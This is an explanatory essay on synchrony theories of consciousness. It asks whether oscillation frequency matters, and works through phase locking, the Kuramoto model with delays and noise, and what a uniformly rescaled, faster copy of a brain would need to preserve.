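# Whether Oscillation Frequency and Timescale Matter for Synchrony Theories of Consciousness

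## Synchrony theories and the question of speed

According to synchrony theories of consciousness, most of which come from neuroscience, subjective experience or its unity depends on groups of neurons whose activity rises and falls in step. A system has subjective experience if there is something it is like to be that system. The most common rhythms in these theories run at tens of cycles per second.

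Pendulum clocks can synchronize as neurons do, and so can electronic circuits and tiny magnetic devices, which can oscillate together at millions or billions of cycles per second. A brain rhythm of 40 cycles per second completes a cycle in 25 milliseconds, while an oscillator running at a billion cycles per second completes one in a nanosecond, 25 million times faster. If consciousness depends on synchronized oscillation, does the speed matter? Most of the early work did not need to ask, because every brain under study ran at roughly the same speed. The question becomes pressing when someone asks what the theories imply about anything other than a brain.

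### Oscillation, phase and locking

A neural oscillation is a rhythmic rise and fall in the electrical activity of a group of neurons. Its frequency is the number of cycles it completes per second, in hertz (Hz). Its phase is how far it has got through the current cycle, given as an angle or as a fraction of the cycle. When two rhythms share a frequency *f* and one trails the other by a time Δ*t*, their phase difference is

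Δφ = *f* × Δ*t* (in cycles; multiply by 360 for degrees).

The phase difference between two rhythms of the same frequency depends on that frequency as well as on the time lag between them. At 40 Hz, a lag of 5 milliseconds is a fifth of a cycle, or 72 degrees. The same lag is only a fiftieth of a cycle at 4 Hz, but five million cycles at one gigahertz.

Phase locking is a stable phase difference between two or more oscillators, and synchrony in the strict sense is locking with a difference near zero. Two perfectly steady rhythms of equal frequency would hold a constant phase difference without influencing each other. *Tuning Neural Synchronization* (Lowet, De Weerd and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats synchronisation as a process in which oscillators that would otherwise drift apart adjust each other's timing. Unconnected rhythms at 40 and 42 Hz slip past each other twice a second. With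 a strong enough connection, the slower one speeds up, the faster one slows down, and the slipping stops. In one example from the paper, the two ends of a mouse hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory, shared a rhythm while kept alive in a dish. When experimenters cut through the tissue between them, each end settled at its own frequency.

Researchers sort brain rhythms into named bands. The band limits below come from Lowet and colleagues, and the last column gives the result of the formula above for a lag of 5 milliseconds.

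| Band | Frequency | Length of one cycle | Share of a cycle taken up by 5 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | 2–4 Hz | 250–500 ms | 1–2% |
| Theta | 4–8 Hz | 125–250 ms | 2–4% |
| Alpha | 8–12 Hz | 83–125 ms | 4–6% |
| Beta | 14–25 Hz | 40–71 ms | 7–13% |
| Gamma | 30–100 Hz | 10–33 ms | 15–50% |

Definitions of the bands vary between authors. The review *The gamma rhythm as a guardian of brain health* cites upper limits for gamma of 90, 120 and 150 Hz. In *Spectral dependence as a framework for neural coordination*, Besosa, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue that the bands mostly reflect the habits of neuroscientists. On their account, a rhythm's frequency depends on the size of the circuit, the time signals take to cross it and the timing of inhibition. The frequency can also change with the stimulus. Lowet and colleagues report that raising the contrast of a picture increases the frequency of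 the gamma rhythm in primary visual cortex by about 20 Hz in monkeys and 10 Hz in people. Any theory that ties consciousness to a frequency range therefore has to account for limits that are partly conventional and a rhythm whose frequency varies within them.

### The binding problem

Interest in synchrony began with the binding problem, the problem of how a brain joins separately processed features into one perceived object or scene. Engel (1998), in *Time, Assemblies, and Consciousness*, notes that the monkey cortex contains more than 30 visual areas, with some cells responding to colour and others to form or direction of motion. When someone sees a red ball beside a green cube, cells for red, green, round and cubic all become active. A green ball beside a red cube would activate the same four groups, so knowing which cells are active is not enough to tell which colour goes with which shape.

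von der Malsburg (1981), in *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function*, traced the difficulty to a gap in conventional brain theory, which had no means of expressing relations between active cells. He proposed that synapses switch quickly between a conducting and a non-conducting state, under the control of correlations in the timing of signals. At the end of the 1980s two German groups, one around Reinhard Eckhorn and the other including Charles Gray and Wolf Singer, found synchronised oscillations in the visual cortex of cats. As Shadlen and Movshon (1999) recount, these groups extended von der Malsburg's idea into a hypothesis about how the visual system solves the binding problem.

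According to this temporal correlation hypothesis, neurons coding features of the same object fire within a few milliseconds of each other, while neurons coding another object fire at other times. In the example, the cells for red and round would fire together, and the cells for green and cubic would fire together at different moments. Firing rates would still encode the features, so timing could encode which features belong together. If downstream cells respond best to spikes that arrive together, they could then pick out one object's features from the rest.

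The basic test uses two electrodes in visual cortex, at sites that respond to different parts of the visual field. Engel reports that the cells at the two sites fire in synchrony when a single object sweeps across both parts. When two objects cross them in opposite directions, the cells remain active but no longer fire in synchrony. Further evidence comes from cats with a squint. Many develop poor vision in one eye, with distorted images and trouble picking out details among nearby contours. Cells driven by that eye fired as much as cells driven by the good eye, but their synchrony was much weaker.

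An experiment on eye movements, which Engel also describes, bears more directly on speed. Researchers stimulated two sites in the cat's superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that steers the eyes. Simultaneous pulses moved the eyes by the average of the movements that each site produced alone. When the pulses were offset by 5 or 10 milliseconds, the eyes moved in the same direction but about twice as far, as though the two movements had been added. An offset of 5 milliseconds mattered because the circuits receiving the pulses are sensitive to timing on that scale. Circuits that worked a million times faster would presumably be sensitive to offsets of nanoseconds. In the temporal correlation hypothesis, whether signals count as synchronous depends on the circuits that receive them.

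The hypothesis has since faced several objections. Besosa and colleagues point out that most of its support is correlational, that gamma appears weaker in humans than in cats, and that synchrony is often faint or intermittent when awake animals view natural scenes. Gamma frequency also depends on contrast, and if a bright patch and a dim patch of one object drive gamma at different frequencies, it is hard to see how the two could lock. One reply, reported in the *guardian* review, is that phase relations can still reflect the stimulus systematically when frequencies differ. A rival account drops precise timing and holds that neurons representing the same object simply fire faster than the others. Engel himself granted in 1998 that definitive evidence for binding by synchrony was missing. The eye-movement result shows that a brain can be sensitive to millisecond timing, but it does not show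 that vision uses that timing for binding.

### Communication through coherence

Pascal Fries, a neuroscientist who had worked with Singer and Engel, turned from asking which cells belong together to asking how one group of cells gets a signal through to another. He published his theory, communication through coherence, in 2005 and revised it in *Rhythms for Cognition* (2015). Coherence measures how consistently two signals keep the same phase relation.

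In one well-supported model of how gamma rhythms arise, excitatory neurons fire together and trigger inhibitory neurons, which silence the circuit until the inhibition wears off and the cycle begins again. The group is therefore receptive to input for only part of each cycle. Spikes that arrive during that part have a strong effect, while the same spikes arriving a few milliseconds later have little. Two groups communicate well when their rhythms keep a phase relation in which the sender's spikes arrive while the receiver is excitable.

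That phase relation need not be zero. If spikes take 5 milliseconds to travel, a sender oscillating at 40 Hz has to be a fifth of a cycle ahead of its receiver. Fries's first version assumed zero lag, but the revised version includes the delay, after recordings showed distant groups of neurons locked with consistent lags. Some theories of consciousness use the distinction between locking with and without a lag. *Hierarchical consciousness*, which models the mind as a set of nested "observer windows", uses "coherence" for locking with a lag between windows that exchange information, and distinguishes this from "synchrony".

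Fries singles out gamma because it modulates excitation quickly enough to escape the inhibition that follows. How quick it must be, in hertz, depends on how long inhibition takes to arrive and fade in the same tissue, here a mammalian brain. Other frequency bands may have other roles. *Enhanced behavioral performance through interareal gamma and beta synchronization* describes gamma influences in the primate visual system that run mainly from lower areas to higher ones, and beta influences that run mainly the other way.

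The environment adds a constraint from outside the tissue. In *I Can't Hear You Both at the Same Time*, Bhat and Ten Oever (2026) consider a sensory area that must follow its input from the world and also receive timely feedback from the prefrontal cortex. Signals over indirect routes can take up to 50 milliseconds. In their simulations, strong coupling to the delayed feedback made the sensory area lag behind its input. When coupling ran only forward, from the sensory area to the prefrontal cortex, the sensory area stayed on time but the feedback arrived at the wrong phase. They suggest that the prefrontal area has to anticipate. They model theta rhythms and make no claim about consciousness, but their results show how the tempo of sensory input can limit which phase relations are useful.

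Whether coherence enables communication between brain areas remains open. *Attentional selection and communication through coherence* describes the objection that two areas may become coherent because they are communicating, in which case the phase relation would result from signal transmission rather than explain it. The paper also describes the supporting evidence as circumstantial.

### From binding to consciousness

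Francis Crick and Christof Koch linked synchronous oscillation to awareness in 1990, with a proposal centred on 40 Hz. Engel, Fries, Singer and two colleagues developed the link more carefully in *Temporal binding, binocular rivalry, and consciousness* (1999), which was published with commentaries. Engel, Fries and colleagues replied to the critics and restated the argument in *Does Time Help to Understand Consciousness?* (1999). Neurons respond better to synchronised spikes than to scattered ones, so synchrony gives a coherent set of signals more impact and gets it passed on. Synchrony thereby selects those signals, and in their view awareness requires selection, so synchrony may be one of the necessary conditions of awareness.

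Their main evidence came from binocular rivalry, which arises when the two eyes see pictures that will not fuse and only one of them is perceived. Rivalry is useful because the percept can change while the stimulus stays the same. In *Synchronization of oscillatory responses in visual cortex correlates with perception* (1997), Fries, Roelfsema and colleagues reported recordings from awake cats with squints. They used mirrors to show each eye a pattern drifting in a different direction, and inferred which pattern the cat perceived from the direction its eyes tracked. Neurons responding to the perceived pattern became more synchronised and those responding to the suppressed pattern became less so, though by Engel's account the two groups did not differ in firing rate. Eye movements are only indirect evidence of awareness, but in humans the tracking direction agrees almost perfectly with the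 reported percept.

Critics questioned what such a correlation shows. Gold objected that a conscious percept is always also a bound one, so the experiment could not show whether synchrony served binding or consciousness. Engel and colleagues replied that binding can occur without consciousness, since some patients who deny seeing a stimulus still show effects of its having been bound. This reply helps to separate the two notions but leaves the cat data as ambiguous as before. Hardcastle argued that synchrony might only be a marker of consciousness, or might be a remote precondition for it, like the supply of oxygen. Engel and colleagues conceded that the experiment did not prove causal relevance. Proof would require abolishing synchrony without changing anything else about neural activity, which they thought very unlikely to be feasible in vertebrates in the near future. The closest case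 they could cite was in insects, where drugs that blocked synchrony without changing average firing rates impaired the discrimination of stimuli.

Synchrony theories can make at least three claims. The marker claim is that synchrony reliably accompanies consciousness, though it may contribute nothing to it. The enabler claim is that synchrony helps bring consciousness about, for instance by selecting which signals get through, though some other mechanism might do the same job. The constituent claim, the strongest of the three, is that the right kind of synchrony is at least part of what consciousness consists in. Engel and colleagues argued for something close to the enabler claim and concluded that their data established at least the marker claim.

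A finding by Revonsuo's group fits the enabler claim better than the constituent claim. Their subjects looked at random-dot patterns in which a shape appears once the two eyes' images fuse. Activity near 40 Hz increased while the percept was forming, but during continuous viewing afterwards it was no stronger for a coherent pattern than for an incoherent one. This is awkward for the constituent claim, because a constituent has to last as long as the experience does, whereas an enabler can stop once the percept has formed. The result doesn't refute the constituent claim, however. Engel and colleagues replied that the study had measured the strength of gamma at single electrodes, and that coherence between sites could have changed undetected.

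In *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness*, Godfrey-Smith (2026) considers similar options for large-scale brain rhythms in general. They might be a by-product, like the hum of an old computer, or they might help keep neural activity under control without contributing to what anyone feels. He thinks they probably do more, perhaps by providing a platform that organises and unifies the exchanges between cells.

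How speed bears on consciousness depends on whether synchrony is a marker, an enabler or a constituent of it. If synchrony is only a marker, synchronized oscillators on a chip are not evidence of consciousness at any frequency, unless the chip also has whatever synchrony marks in the brain. If synchrony is an enabler, speed matters to the extent that its role requires it. Those who claim that synchrony is a constituent have to specify which of its features are constitutive, and frequency is one of several candidates.

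### Four answers

Engel and colleagues explicitly denied holding a "40-Hz thesis". They wrote that synchrony was the essential feature and that signals with no rhythm can synchronise. They added that gamma oscillations may be especially good at linking distant brain areas, which would make frequency helpful but not essential. Their position is compatible with four different views of what a synchrony theory requires.

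The frequency view holds that consciousness requires oscillation within a particular frequency range. A chip whose oscillators synchronize at a gigahertz does not meet this requirement, however closely its pattern of phases matches a brain's.

The window view holds that consciousness requires integration over a certain duration, whatever the frequency. If that duration were a tenth of a second, the gigahertz chip could meet this requirement by combining events across a hundred million cycles.

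On the relative-speed view, consciousness requires a certain ratio between a system's internal speed and that of its environment. The chip might not meet this requirement in a world where events happen at the speed of footsteps and speech, but it might meet it in a simulated world that ran as fast as the chip did.

According to the structure-only view, whether a system is conscious depends only on the pattern of phase relations and the causes of that pattern. Uniform rescaling, which speeds up or slows down every process in the system, including delays, by the same factor, would therefore make no difference.

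A theory may combine these. Someone could hold that the right pattern of phase relations is indispensable and that it must also persist for a minimum duration, which joins the structural requirement to a window. (The structure-only view, because of its "only", rules such additions out.)

Each requirement also raises two separate questions, whether consciousness can occur without it and whether it is enough by itself. Engel read Crick and Koch as implying that synchronous oscillation was sufficient for awareness, which he rejected, though he accepted that it might be necessary. Some early recordings support him, since researchers found synchrony in the visual cortex of both anaesthetised and awake cats and monkeys. A test of necessity would look for conscious perception without the rhythm. The *guardian* review describes recordings from the surface of the human visual cortex in which striped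 patterns reliably produced narrow-band gamma, while pictures of faces and houses did so at only a fraction of the electrodes, even though people consciously see both. The reviewers reply that averaging over many trials can hide short bursts of gamma, so the rhythm may have been present.

The frequency view is much easier to defend as a claim about what is necessary for consciousness than as a claim about what is sufficient. The generators of an electricity grid lock at 50 or 60 Hz, which is inside the gamma band, so if gamma-band locking were sufficient, the grid would be conscious. The structure-only view has the same problem with synchronized pendulum clocks unless it specifies which patterns of phase relations count and what must cause them.

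## What phase locking keeps when everything runs faster

The structure-only view is based on the assumption that a group of oscillators could run millions of times faster and still lock in the same pattern, for the same reasons. We can determine mathematically whether that is possible, and under what conditions. Most work on the question starts from a model that the physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto introduced in 1975.

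### The Kuramoto model

Rodrigues, Peron and colleagues (2015), in *The Kuramoto model in complex networks*, trace the model's origins partly to brain research. The mathematician Norbert Wiener suspected that alpha rhythms arise in the same way as the synchronised flashing of fireflies. Arthur Winfree turned the idea into equations and found in simulations that synchrony sets in at a threshold, once the oscillators influence each other strongly enough to overcome their differences in frequency. Kuramoto simplified Winfree's equations until he could solve them:

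dθᵢ/d*t* = ωᵢ + (*K*/*N*) Σⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of oscillators, and θᵢ is the phase of oscillator *i* in radians (2π per cycle). The left-hand side is the rate at which that phase advances. The natural frequency ωᵢ is the rate at which it would advance on its own, and the coupling strength *K* sets how strongly the oscillators affect one another. The sum runs over all the oscillators. An oscillator *j* slightly ahead of *i* makes the sine positive and speeds *i* up, while one slightly behind slows it down.

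With two oscillators, the phase difference φ changes at the rate Δω − *K* sin φ, where Δω is the difference between their natural frequencies. They lock if *K* is at least Δω, and they settle where sin φ = Δω/*K*. Suppose the rhythms run at 40 and 42 Hz and *K* is 4 Hz. (Strictly, ω and *K* are in radians per second, but dividing both by 2π gives hertz and doesn't change their ratio.) The sine is then 0.5, so the faster rhythm leads by 30 degrees, even though there is no signal delay. As Lowet and colleagues point out, a measured lag between two brain areas can therefore reflect a difference in natural frequency as well as travel time.

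Lowet and colleagues tested this trade-off between frequency difference and coupling in the visual cortex of awake macaques. They varied local image contrast to change the gamma frequency at neighbouring sites, and used the distance between sites as a stand-in for coupling. They report that locking occurred in a roughly triangular region, known as an Arnold tongue, in which larger frequency differences required stronger coupling. The preferred phase difference also varied across the region as the theory predicts.

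For larger groups, Kuramoto defined an order parameter *r*, which measures how synchronised the whole group is:

*r* e^(iψ) = (1/*N*) Σⱼ e^(iθⱼ)

(The i in the exponents is the square root of −1.) One can picture each oscillator as a dot running round a circle of radius 1. The average position of the dots lies at a distance *r* from the centre, in the direction ψ. The distance *r* is 1 if all the dots are together and 0 if they are evenly spread. In a finite group, *r* is rarely exactly 0 even without synchrony, because random fluctuations are of order 1/√*N*, as *Interplay of sync and swarm* (2025) notes. For a hundred oscillators, that is about 0.1.

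The order parameter also simplifies the model, which becomes dθᵢ/d*t* = ωᵢ + *K* *r* sin(ψ − θᵢ). Each oscillator responds to the group's average phase, with a pull of strength *Kr*. As more oscillators synchronise, *r* rises and the pull gets stronger, so still more synchronise. Oscillators whose natural frequencies lie within *Kr* of the average frequency lock to the group, and the rest drift.

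### Speeding up and shifting

Suppose the phases θᵢ(*t*) solve Kuramoto's equation. If the same motion runs *c* times faster, each oscillator has at time *t* the phase it originally had at time *ct*. Every phase then changes *c* times as fast, so the right-hand side of the equation must also be *c* times larger. Multiplying every ωᵢ and *K* by *c* does this. The faster system passes through the same arrangements of phases in the same order, and *r* follows the same curve, compressed in time.

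This change is easy to confuse with another, in which every natural frequency increases by the same amount and *K* stays the same. The phase differences θⱼ − θᵢ then do not change, because the extra rotation is common to all the oscillators and cancels. Physicists use this to simplify the problem by moving to a rotating frame, which is like watching runners on a circular track from a car going round at their average speed. *Quantum synchronization* (2026) describes how the average phase stands still in this frame. The mean frequency therefore has no effect on locking in this model. Lowet and colleagues similarly suggest that, in the brain, a mismatch of 1 Hz might have much the same effect on theta rhythms as on gamma, though they add that little is known about how coupling differs between bands.

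A worked example shows how the two changes differ. Let the natural frequencies follow a Lorentzian distribution, a bell-like curve with heavy tails, centred on 40 Hz. Its half-width γ is the distance from the centre at which the curve falls to half its peak, here 1 Hz. Kuramoto's general formula puts the threshold for synchrony at *K*_c = 2/(π*g*), where *g* is the height of the curve at its peak. For a Lorentzian that height is 1/(πγ), so

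*K*_c = 2γ, and above the threshold *r* = √(1 − *K*_c/*K*).

With *K* at 4 Hz and the threshold at 2 Hz, *r* is the square root of a half, or about 0.71, and roughly 78% of the oscillators are locked.

Ott and Antonsen (2008), in *Low Dimensional Behavior of Large Systems of Globally Coupled Oscillators*, derived an equation for how *r* changes over time and where it ends up. The equation gives the speed at which synchrony builds up from a nearly disordered start. The table compares the original group with one whose frequencies have only been shifted and one in which everything runs ten million times faster.

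| | Original | Frequency shifted | Everything rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre frequency | 40 Hz | 400 MHz | 400 MHz |
| Half-width γ | 1 Hz | 1 Hz | 10 MHz |
| Coupling *K* | 4 Hz | 4 Hz | 40 MHz |
| Final *r* | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Time for weak synchrony to grow 2.7-fold | 159 ms | 159 ms | 15.9 ns |
| The same time in cycles | 6.4 | 64 million | 6.4 |

All three groups end up equally synchronised, but the shifted group takes 64 million of its own cycles to get there, while the original takes six. Only the rescaled group matches the original in every respect except speed. Multiplying the natural frequencies by ten million while leaving *K* at 4 Hz would produce no synchrony, because the threshold would rise to 20 MHz.

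### What delays change

Kuramoto's oscillators influence each other instantly, which neurons cannot do. In *Time Delay in the Kuramoto Model of Coupled Oscillators*, Yeung and Strogatz (1999) compare the problem of delay to a stadium full of fans trying to clap in unison. Even if the fans all clapped at the same moment, none of them would hear the claps together, because the sound from the far side would arrive late.

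In their version of the model, each oscillator responds to the phase that the others had a time τ earlier. During this delay, the common rotation advances by an angle Ωτ, where Ω is the frequency of the rotating frame, so it no longer cancels when one oscillator's present phase is compared with another's past phase. A shift in frequency therefore appears in the equation as an extra phase lag. The effect depends on frequency multiplied by delay, the fraction of a cycle that passes while the signal travels.

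If all the oscillators are identical, with natural frequency ω₀, Yeung and Strogatz find that they can rotate in perfect synchrony at any frequency Ω that satisfies

Ω = ω₀ − *K* sin(Ωτ),

provided that cos(Ωτ) is positive. Leaving out whole cycles, the delay must be shorter than a quarter of a cycle or longer than three quarters. With a natural frequency of 40 Hz, coupling of 4 Hz and a delay of 5 milliseconds, the group settles at about 36.4 Hz. Delay has slowed the common rhythm below the frequency of any of its members.

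Delay also affects whether synchrony arises. For a Lorentzian spread of natural frequencies with half-width γ, the coupling threshold becomes 2γ/cos(Ωτ), where τ is the delay and Ω is the frequency at which synchrony first appears. With a half-width of 1 Hz and a delay of 5 milliseconds, the threshold is about 2.1 Hz for a group centred on 10 Hz, close to the 2 Hz it would be without delay, but about 5.3 Hz for a group centred on 40 Hz. Coupling of 4 Hz would synchronise the slower group but not the faster one, even though both have the same connections, delay and spread.

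If everything runs ten million times faster, 40 Hz becomes 400 MHz, and the fifth of a cycle that took 5 milliseconds takes half a nanosecond. If the delay also shrinks to half a nanosecond, every term in the equations keeps its relation to the others, and the faster group behaves exactly as the slower one did. If the delay stays at 5 milliseconds, it lasts two million cycles, and a change of just 200 Hz in the common frequency shifts the arriving signals by a whole cycle. Identical oscillators with coupling of 40 MHz would then have about 400,000 stable synchronised frequencies, where the original group had one. With delays, therefore, the frequency can't be shifted alone without affecting the group's behaviour, but all the timescales can still be rescaled together, though shorter delays restrict how large the system can be.

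A delay can be too small a fraction of the cycle to matter. Yeung and Strogatz estimate that sound takes about 10 milliseconds to travel between crickets 3 metres apart, while the insects chirp every 300 to 500 milliseconds. The delay is 2 to 3% of a cycle, and they conclude that crickets can probably ignore it.

Phase relations between brain regions can change when the regions oscillate faster but the signals between them don't speed up. Petkoski and Jirsa (2019), in *Transmission time delays organize the brain network synchronization*, simulated 68 regions of the human cortex, with connections taken from brain scans and signals travelling at 5 metres per second. The mean delay was 6.5 milliseconds within a hemisphere and 19.6 milliseconds between hemispheres. When the regions oscillated at 5 Hz, the two hemispheres locked in phase. At 20 Hz they locked in antiphase, with one at its peak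 when the other was at its trough. The delay between hemispheres takes up about a tenth of a cycle at 5 Hz but about two fifths at 20 Hz, which is past the quarter-cycle limit for in-phase locking. If signal speed had also increased fourfold, to 20 metres per second, each delay would have taken up the same fraction of a cycle as before.

Electronic clocks follow similar rules. Punetha and Wetzel (2019), in *How clock heterogeneity affects synchronization and can enhance stability*, studied phase-locked loops, circuits that adjust their own frequency to match incoming signals. They found that making the delays between two clocks unequal doesn't change their common frequency or stability if the average delay stays the same. However, the phase difference between the clocks changes in proportion to the difference between the delays. So if a theory depends on the pattern of phases, preserving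 the average delay is not enough, and a faster copy has to shorten each delay by the same factor.

### Noise, membranes and learning

Random disturbances also have a rate. In the version of the model with noise, each phase wanders at random with a strength *D*, and Yeung and Strogatz's threshold for a Lorentzian spread without delay becomes 2(γ + *D*). Noise raises the coupling needed, much as a wider spread of frequencies would. Suppose γ is 1 Hz, *D* is 0.5 Hz and *K* is 4 Hz. The threshold is then 3 Hz, three quarters of the coupling. If engineers sped up everything except the noise by ten million, the threshold would be almost exactly half the coupling, and the copy would be more synchronised than the original. In a faithful copy, *D* has to rise by the same factor as everything else, so that the phases wander as far in each cycle as they do in the original.

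Synchrony depends on the form of the variation as well as its size. *Approximate solution to the stochastic Kuramoto model* (2013) compares groups whose coupling exceeds their own threshold by the same proportion. A Lorentzian spread of frequencies hinders synchrony most, random noise less, and a Gaussian spread least.

Neurons also have timescales that phase oscillators lack. The membrane time constant is roughly how long a neuron's voltage takes to settle after an input, and it determines which spikes arrive close enough together to add up. A time constant of 10 milliseconds is 0.4 of a cycle at 40 Hz, and to stay at that fraction at 400 MHz it would have to be 1 nanosecond. Similarly, if a synapse strengthens when two neurons fire within 20 milliseconds of each other, the corresponding window in the faster copy is 2 nanoseconds. If the window stayed at 20 milliseconds, the copy would strengthen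 synapses between neurons that fired up to millions of cycles apart, and its connections would soon stop matching the original's.

BrainScaleS-2 is a chip developed at Heidelberg University. Its analogue circuits behave like neurons and synapses but have time constants about a thousand times shorter, according to *Versatile emulation of spiking neural networks on an accelerated neuromorphic substrate* (2019). On-board processors handle learning. *DelGrad* (2024) reports that researchers also gave the chip adjustable conduction delays by using spare neurons to hold spikes before passing them on.

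Connecting several chips introduced a delay that did not shrink with the system's other timescales. In *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system*, Ilmberger and Schemmel (2025) measured 0.9 to 1.3 microseconds for a spike to get from one chip to another. That would be negligible in a brain, but at a thousandfold speed-up it corresponds to about a millisecond of biological time. They judge it acceptable because it is about ten times shorter than typical membrane time constants, which are scaled down too. For networks where the delay causes problems, they suggest running the neurons more slowly, which makes the fixed delay relatively smaller. A thousandfold speed-up is thus feasible in hardware, but designers have to manage each ratio between timescales separately.

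Animals provide a less tidy example. Tang, Goeritz and colleagues (2010), in *Precise Temperature Compensation of Phase in a Rhythmic Motor Pattern*, warmed the cluster of neurons that controls food filtering in a crab's stomach. Three groups of these neurons fire in a repeating sequence. As the temperature rose from 7 to 23 °C, the rhythm sped up from 0.7 to 2.9 cycles per second, but each group kept firing at the same point in the cycle. The voltage recordings nearly coincided when the researchers stretched them to a common cycle length.

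The crab ganglion's rhythm keeps its phases as it warms and speeds up, but the processes that produce the rhythm do not all speed up by the same factor. Over the temperature range tested, the researchers found that one potassium current switched off roughly eight times faster, while the electrical conductance of one of the neurons only doubled. Even speeding up every channel equally does not guarantee a stable pattern. In a set of 1,270 model neurons warmed this way, only about 60% kept firing in bursts and quickened steadily, and about a third of those failed to keep the proportions of their cycle. The crab evidently has a combination of currents that holds the phases steady even as the currents' relative speeds change. Proponents of a theory on which both the pattern and its causes matter have to decide whether the warm ganglion has the same structure as the cold one.

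### Nested rhythms and passing synchrony

A brain has many rhythms at once, and fast ones tend to strengthen and weaken with the phase of slower ones. In *A brain basis of dynamical intelligence for AI and computational neuroscience*, Monaco, Rajan and Hwang (2021) write that every known oscillation in mammals is nested in a slower one. They also report that each frequency band is about 2.7 times as fast as the one below it, which limits interference between bands.

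Some theories give these ratios a function. On one account of short-term memory, each gamma cycle holds one item and each theta cycle holds the whole list. *Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* gives the example of someone with gamma at 42 Hz and theta at 7 Hz, who should be able to hold six items. Doubling both frequencies would leave the prediction at six, while slowing theta alone should raise it. *The speed of parietal theta frequency drives visuospatial working memory capacity* describes a test using weak currents to stimulate the parietal cortex at either 4 or 7 Hz. Lowet and colleagues cite work in which slowing parietal theta increased memory capacity.

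The ratio need not be exact. Recordings in *On cross-frequency phase-phase coupling between theta and gamma oscillations in the hippocampus* suggest that the points in the theta cycle where gamma cycles begin drift from one theta cycle to the next. If so, a faster copy should preserve the average number of gamma cycles per theta cycle and the size of the drift, which is again a fraction of a cycle.

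Wolfgang Klimesch, a psychologist at the University of Salzburg, goes further and describes the rhythms of the conscious brain in terms of ratios. In *An algorithm for the EEG frequency architecture of consciousness* (2013), he argues that whole-number ratios allow two rhythms to meet regularly at their excitable phases. According to *The frequency architecture of brain and brain body oscillations*, a ratio of about 1.618, the golden mean, does most to keep them apart. The paper also cites evidence of 1:4 coupling while people hold pictures in memory. His ratios differ from the factor of 2.7 that Monaco and colleagues report, but changing every frequency by the same factor would leave both sets of ratios intact. Such an architecture supports the frequency view less than its list of bands might suggest, because the ratios don't determine the frequencies in hertz.

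Locking in the brain is also usually brief. Groups of regions synchronise, separate and form new groups, a behaviour called metastability. The two-oscillator equation shows how this can happen in a simple case. If the rhythms differ by 2 Hz and the coupling is 1.9 Hz, the coupling is slightly too weak to lock them. Each slip then takes about 1.6 seconds, compared with half a second without coupling, and the rhythms spend much of that time close to a quarter of a cycle apart. *Strange attractors* describes such a system as lingering near a coordinated state that no longer quite exists.

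Cabral, Castaldo and colleagues (2022) simulated temporary synchrony across a whole brain in *Metastable oscillatory modes emerge from synchronization in the brain spacetime connectome*. Each of the 90 simulated regions responds to random input with a fading 40 Hz oscillation. When the coupling is moderate and signals take time to travel, clusters of regions temporarily lock at much lower frequencies, including alpha. The simulated rhythms came closest to magnetic recordings from 89 resting people when the average delay was between 2 and 11 milliseconds. Cabral and colleagues estimate the common frequency as the natural frequency divided by 1 + *KN*τ, which for small delays agrees with Yeung and Strogatz's equation when the coupling is written the same way.

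In this simulation, a 10 Hz rhythm can arise even though nothing oscillates at 10 Hz by itself. Lengthening the average delay from 3 to 20 milliseconds, with the coupling unchanged, moved the strongest links between regions from alpha to delta. Dividing every delay by ten million and multiplying every rate by ten million would leave *KN*τ unchanged. The alpha rhythm would become a 100 MHz rhythm, and a 200-millisecond episode of synchrony would last 20 nanoseconds, which is still two cycles.

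### What a faster copy must preserve

Each of these cases depends on quantities without units, in which the seconds cancel. The table gives illustrative values for a slow system and a copy running ten million times faster.

| Quantity | Slow system | Faster copy | Value in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency spread ÷ coupling | 1 Hz ÷ 4 Hz | 10 MHz ÷ 40 MHz | 0.25 |
| Centre frequency ÷ coupling | 40 Hz ÷ 4 Hz | 400 MHz ÷ 40 MHz | 10 |
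| Noise strength ÷ coupling | 0.5 Hz ÷ 4 Hz | 5 MHz ÷ 40 MHz | 0.125 |
| Frequency × conduction delay | 40 Hz × 5 ms | 400 MHz × 0.5 ns | 0.2 |
| Frequency × membrane time constant | 40 Hz × 10 ms | 400 MHz × 1 ns | 0.4 |
| Frequency × learning window | 40 Hz × 20 ms | 400 MHz × 2 ns | 0.8 |
| Gamma frequency ÷ theta frequency | 42 Hz ÷ 7 Hz | 420 MHz ÷ 70 MHz | 6 |
| Frequency × length of a locked episode | 10 Hz × 200 ms | 100 MHz × 20 ns | 2 |

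The copy must also have the same number of oscillators, the same wiring with the same relative strengths, and the same shape of frequency distribution. Phase lags, the ratios between nested rhythms and the length of locked episodes result from the other quantities, so they do not need to be set separately.

System B is a rescaled copy of system A if their parts correspond one to one and B obeys A's equations with every rate multiplied by some number *c* and every delay divided by *c*. If both start in the same state, B goes through the same phases as A, *c* times faster. If there is noise, B goes through them with the same probabilities. The structure-only view holds that, for any *c*, B is conscious if and only if A is.

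The definition requires matching equations because matching phases are too easy to produce. Someone could record the phases of a brain's oscillators and program a set of unconnected oscillators to replay them. The two systems would look alike until something disturbed one oscillator, when the others would adjust only in the brain. The definition also excludes systems in which only the frequency has been shifted. A theorist who thinks only phase differences matter could count those as equivalent too, at least where delays are negligible, but would have to accept that an episode of locking may last six cycles or 64 million.

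Uniform rescaling changes the speed of the system but not of its surroundings. *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (2015) notes that an earlier BrainScaleS design could not produce time constants long enough to interact with the world in real time. On the relative-speed view, the table would also include the ratio of the system's speed to the world's.

None of this proves that a rescaled copy of a conscious brain would be conscious. The argument about time applies to any process that equations of this kind describe, including digestion and the weather, and amounts to little more than measuring with a faster clock. A defender of the frequency view can accept it and still hold that experience depends on hertz as well as on ratios. Similarly, if physicists shrink a beam's wavelength and all their apparatus by the same factor, the interference pattern keeps its shape,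 but people may no longer see it because the eye responds only to certain wavelengths. The frequency view needs something that makes absolute frequency matter for consciousness, as the eye makes absolute wavelength matter for vision, and the window view needs something similar for its fixed duration. The equations for locking contain no preferred unit of time, so any reason to believe in such a thing would have to come from experiments and from arguments about minds that run at different speeds.

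## Theories that name a frequency

Several theories of consciousness name a frequency, ranging from one cycle every hundred seconds to millions of cycles per second. Some theorists name a rate only because they found it in brain recordings. To show that frequency matters, they would also have to show that no other rate would work, and very few of them try to do so.

### The 40 Hz hypothesis

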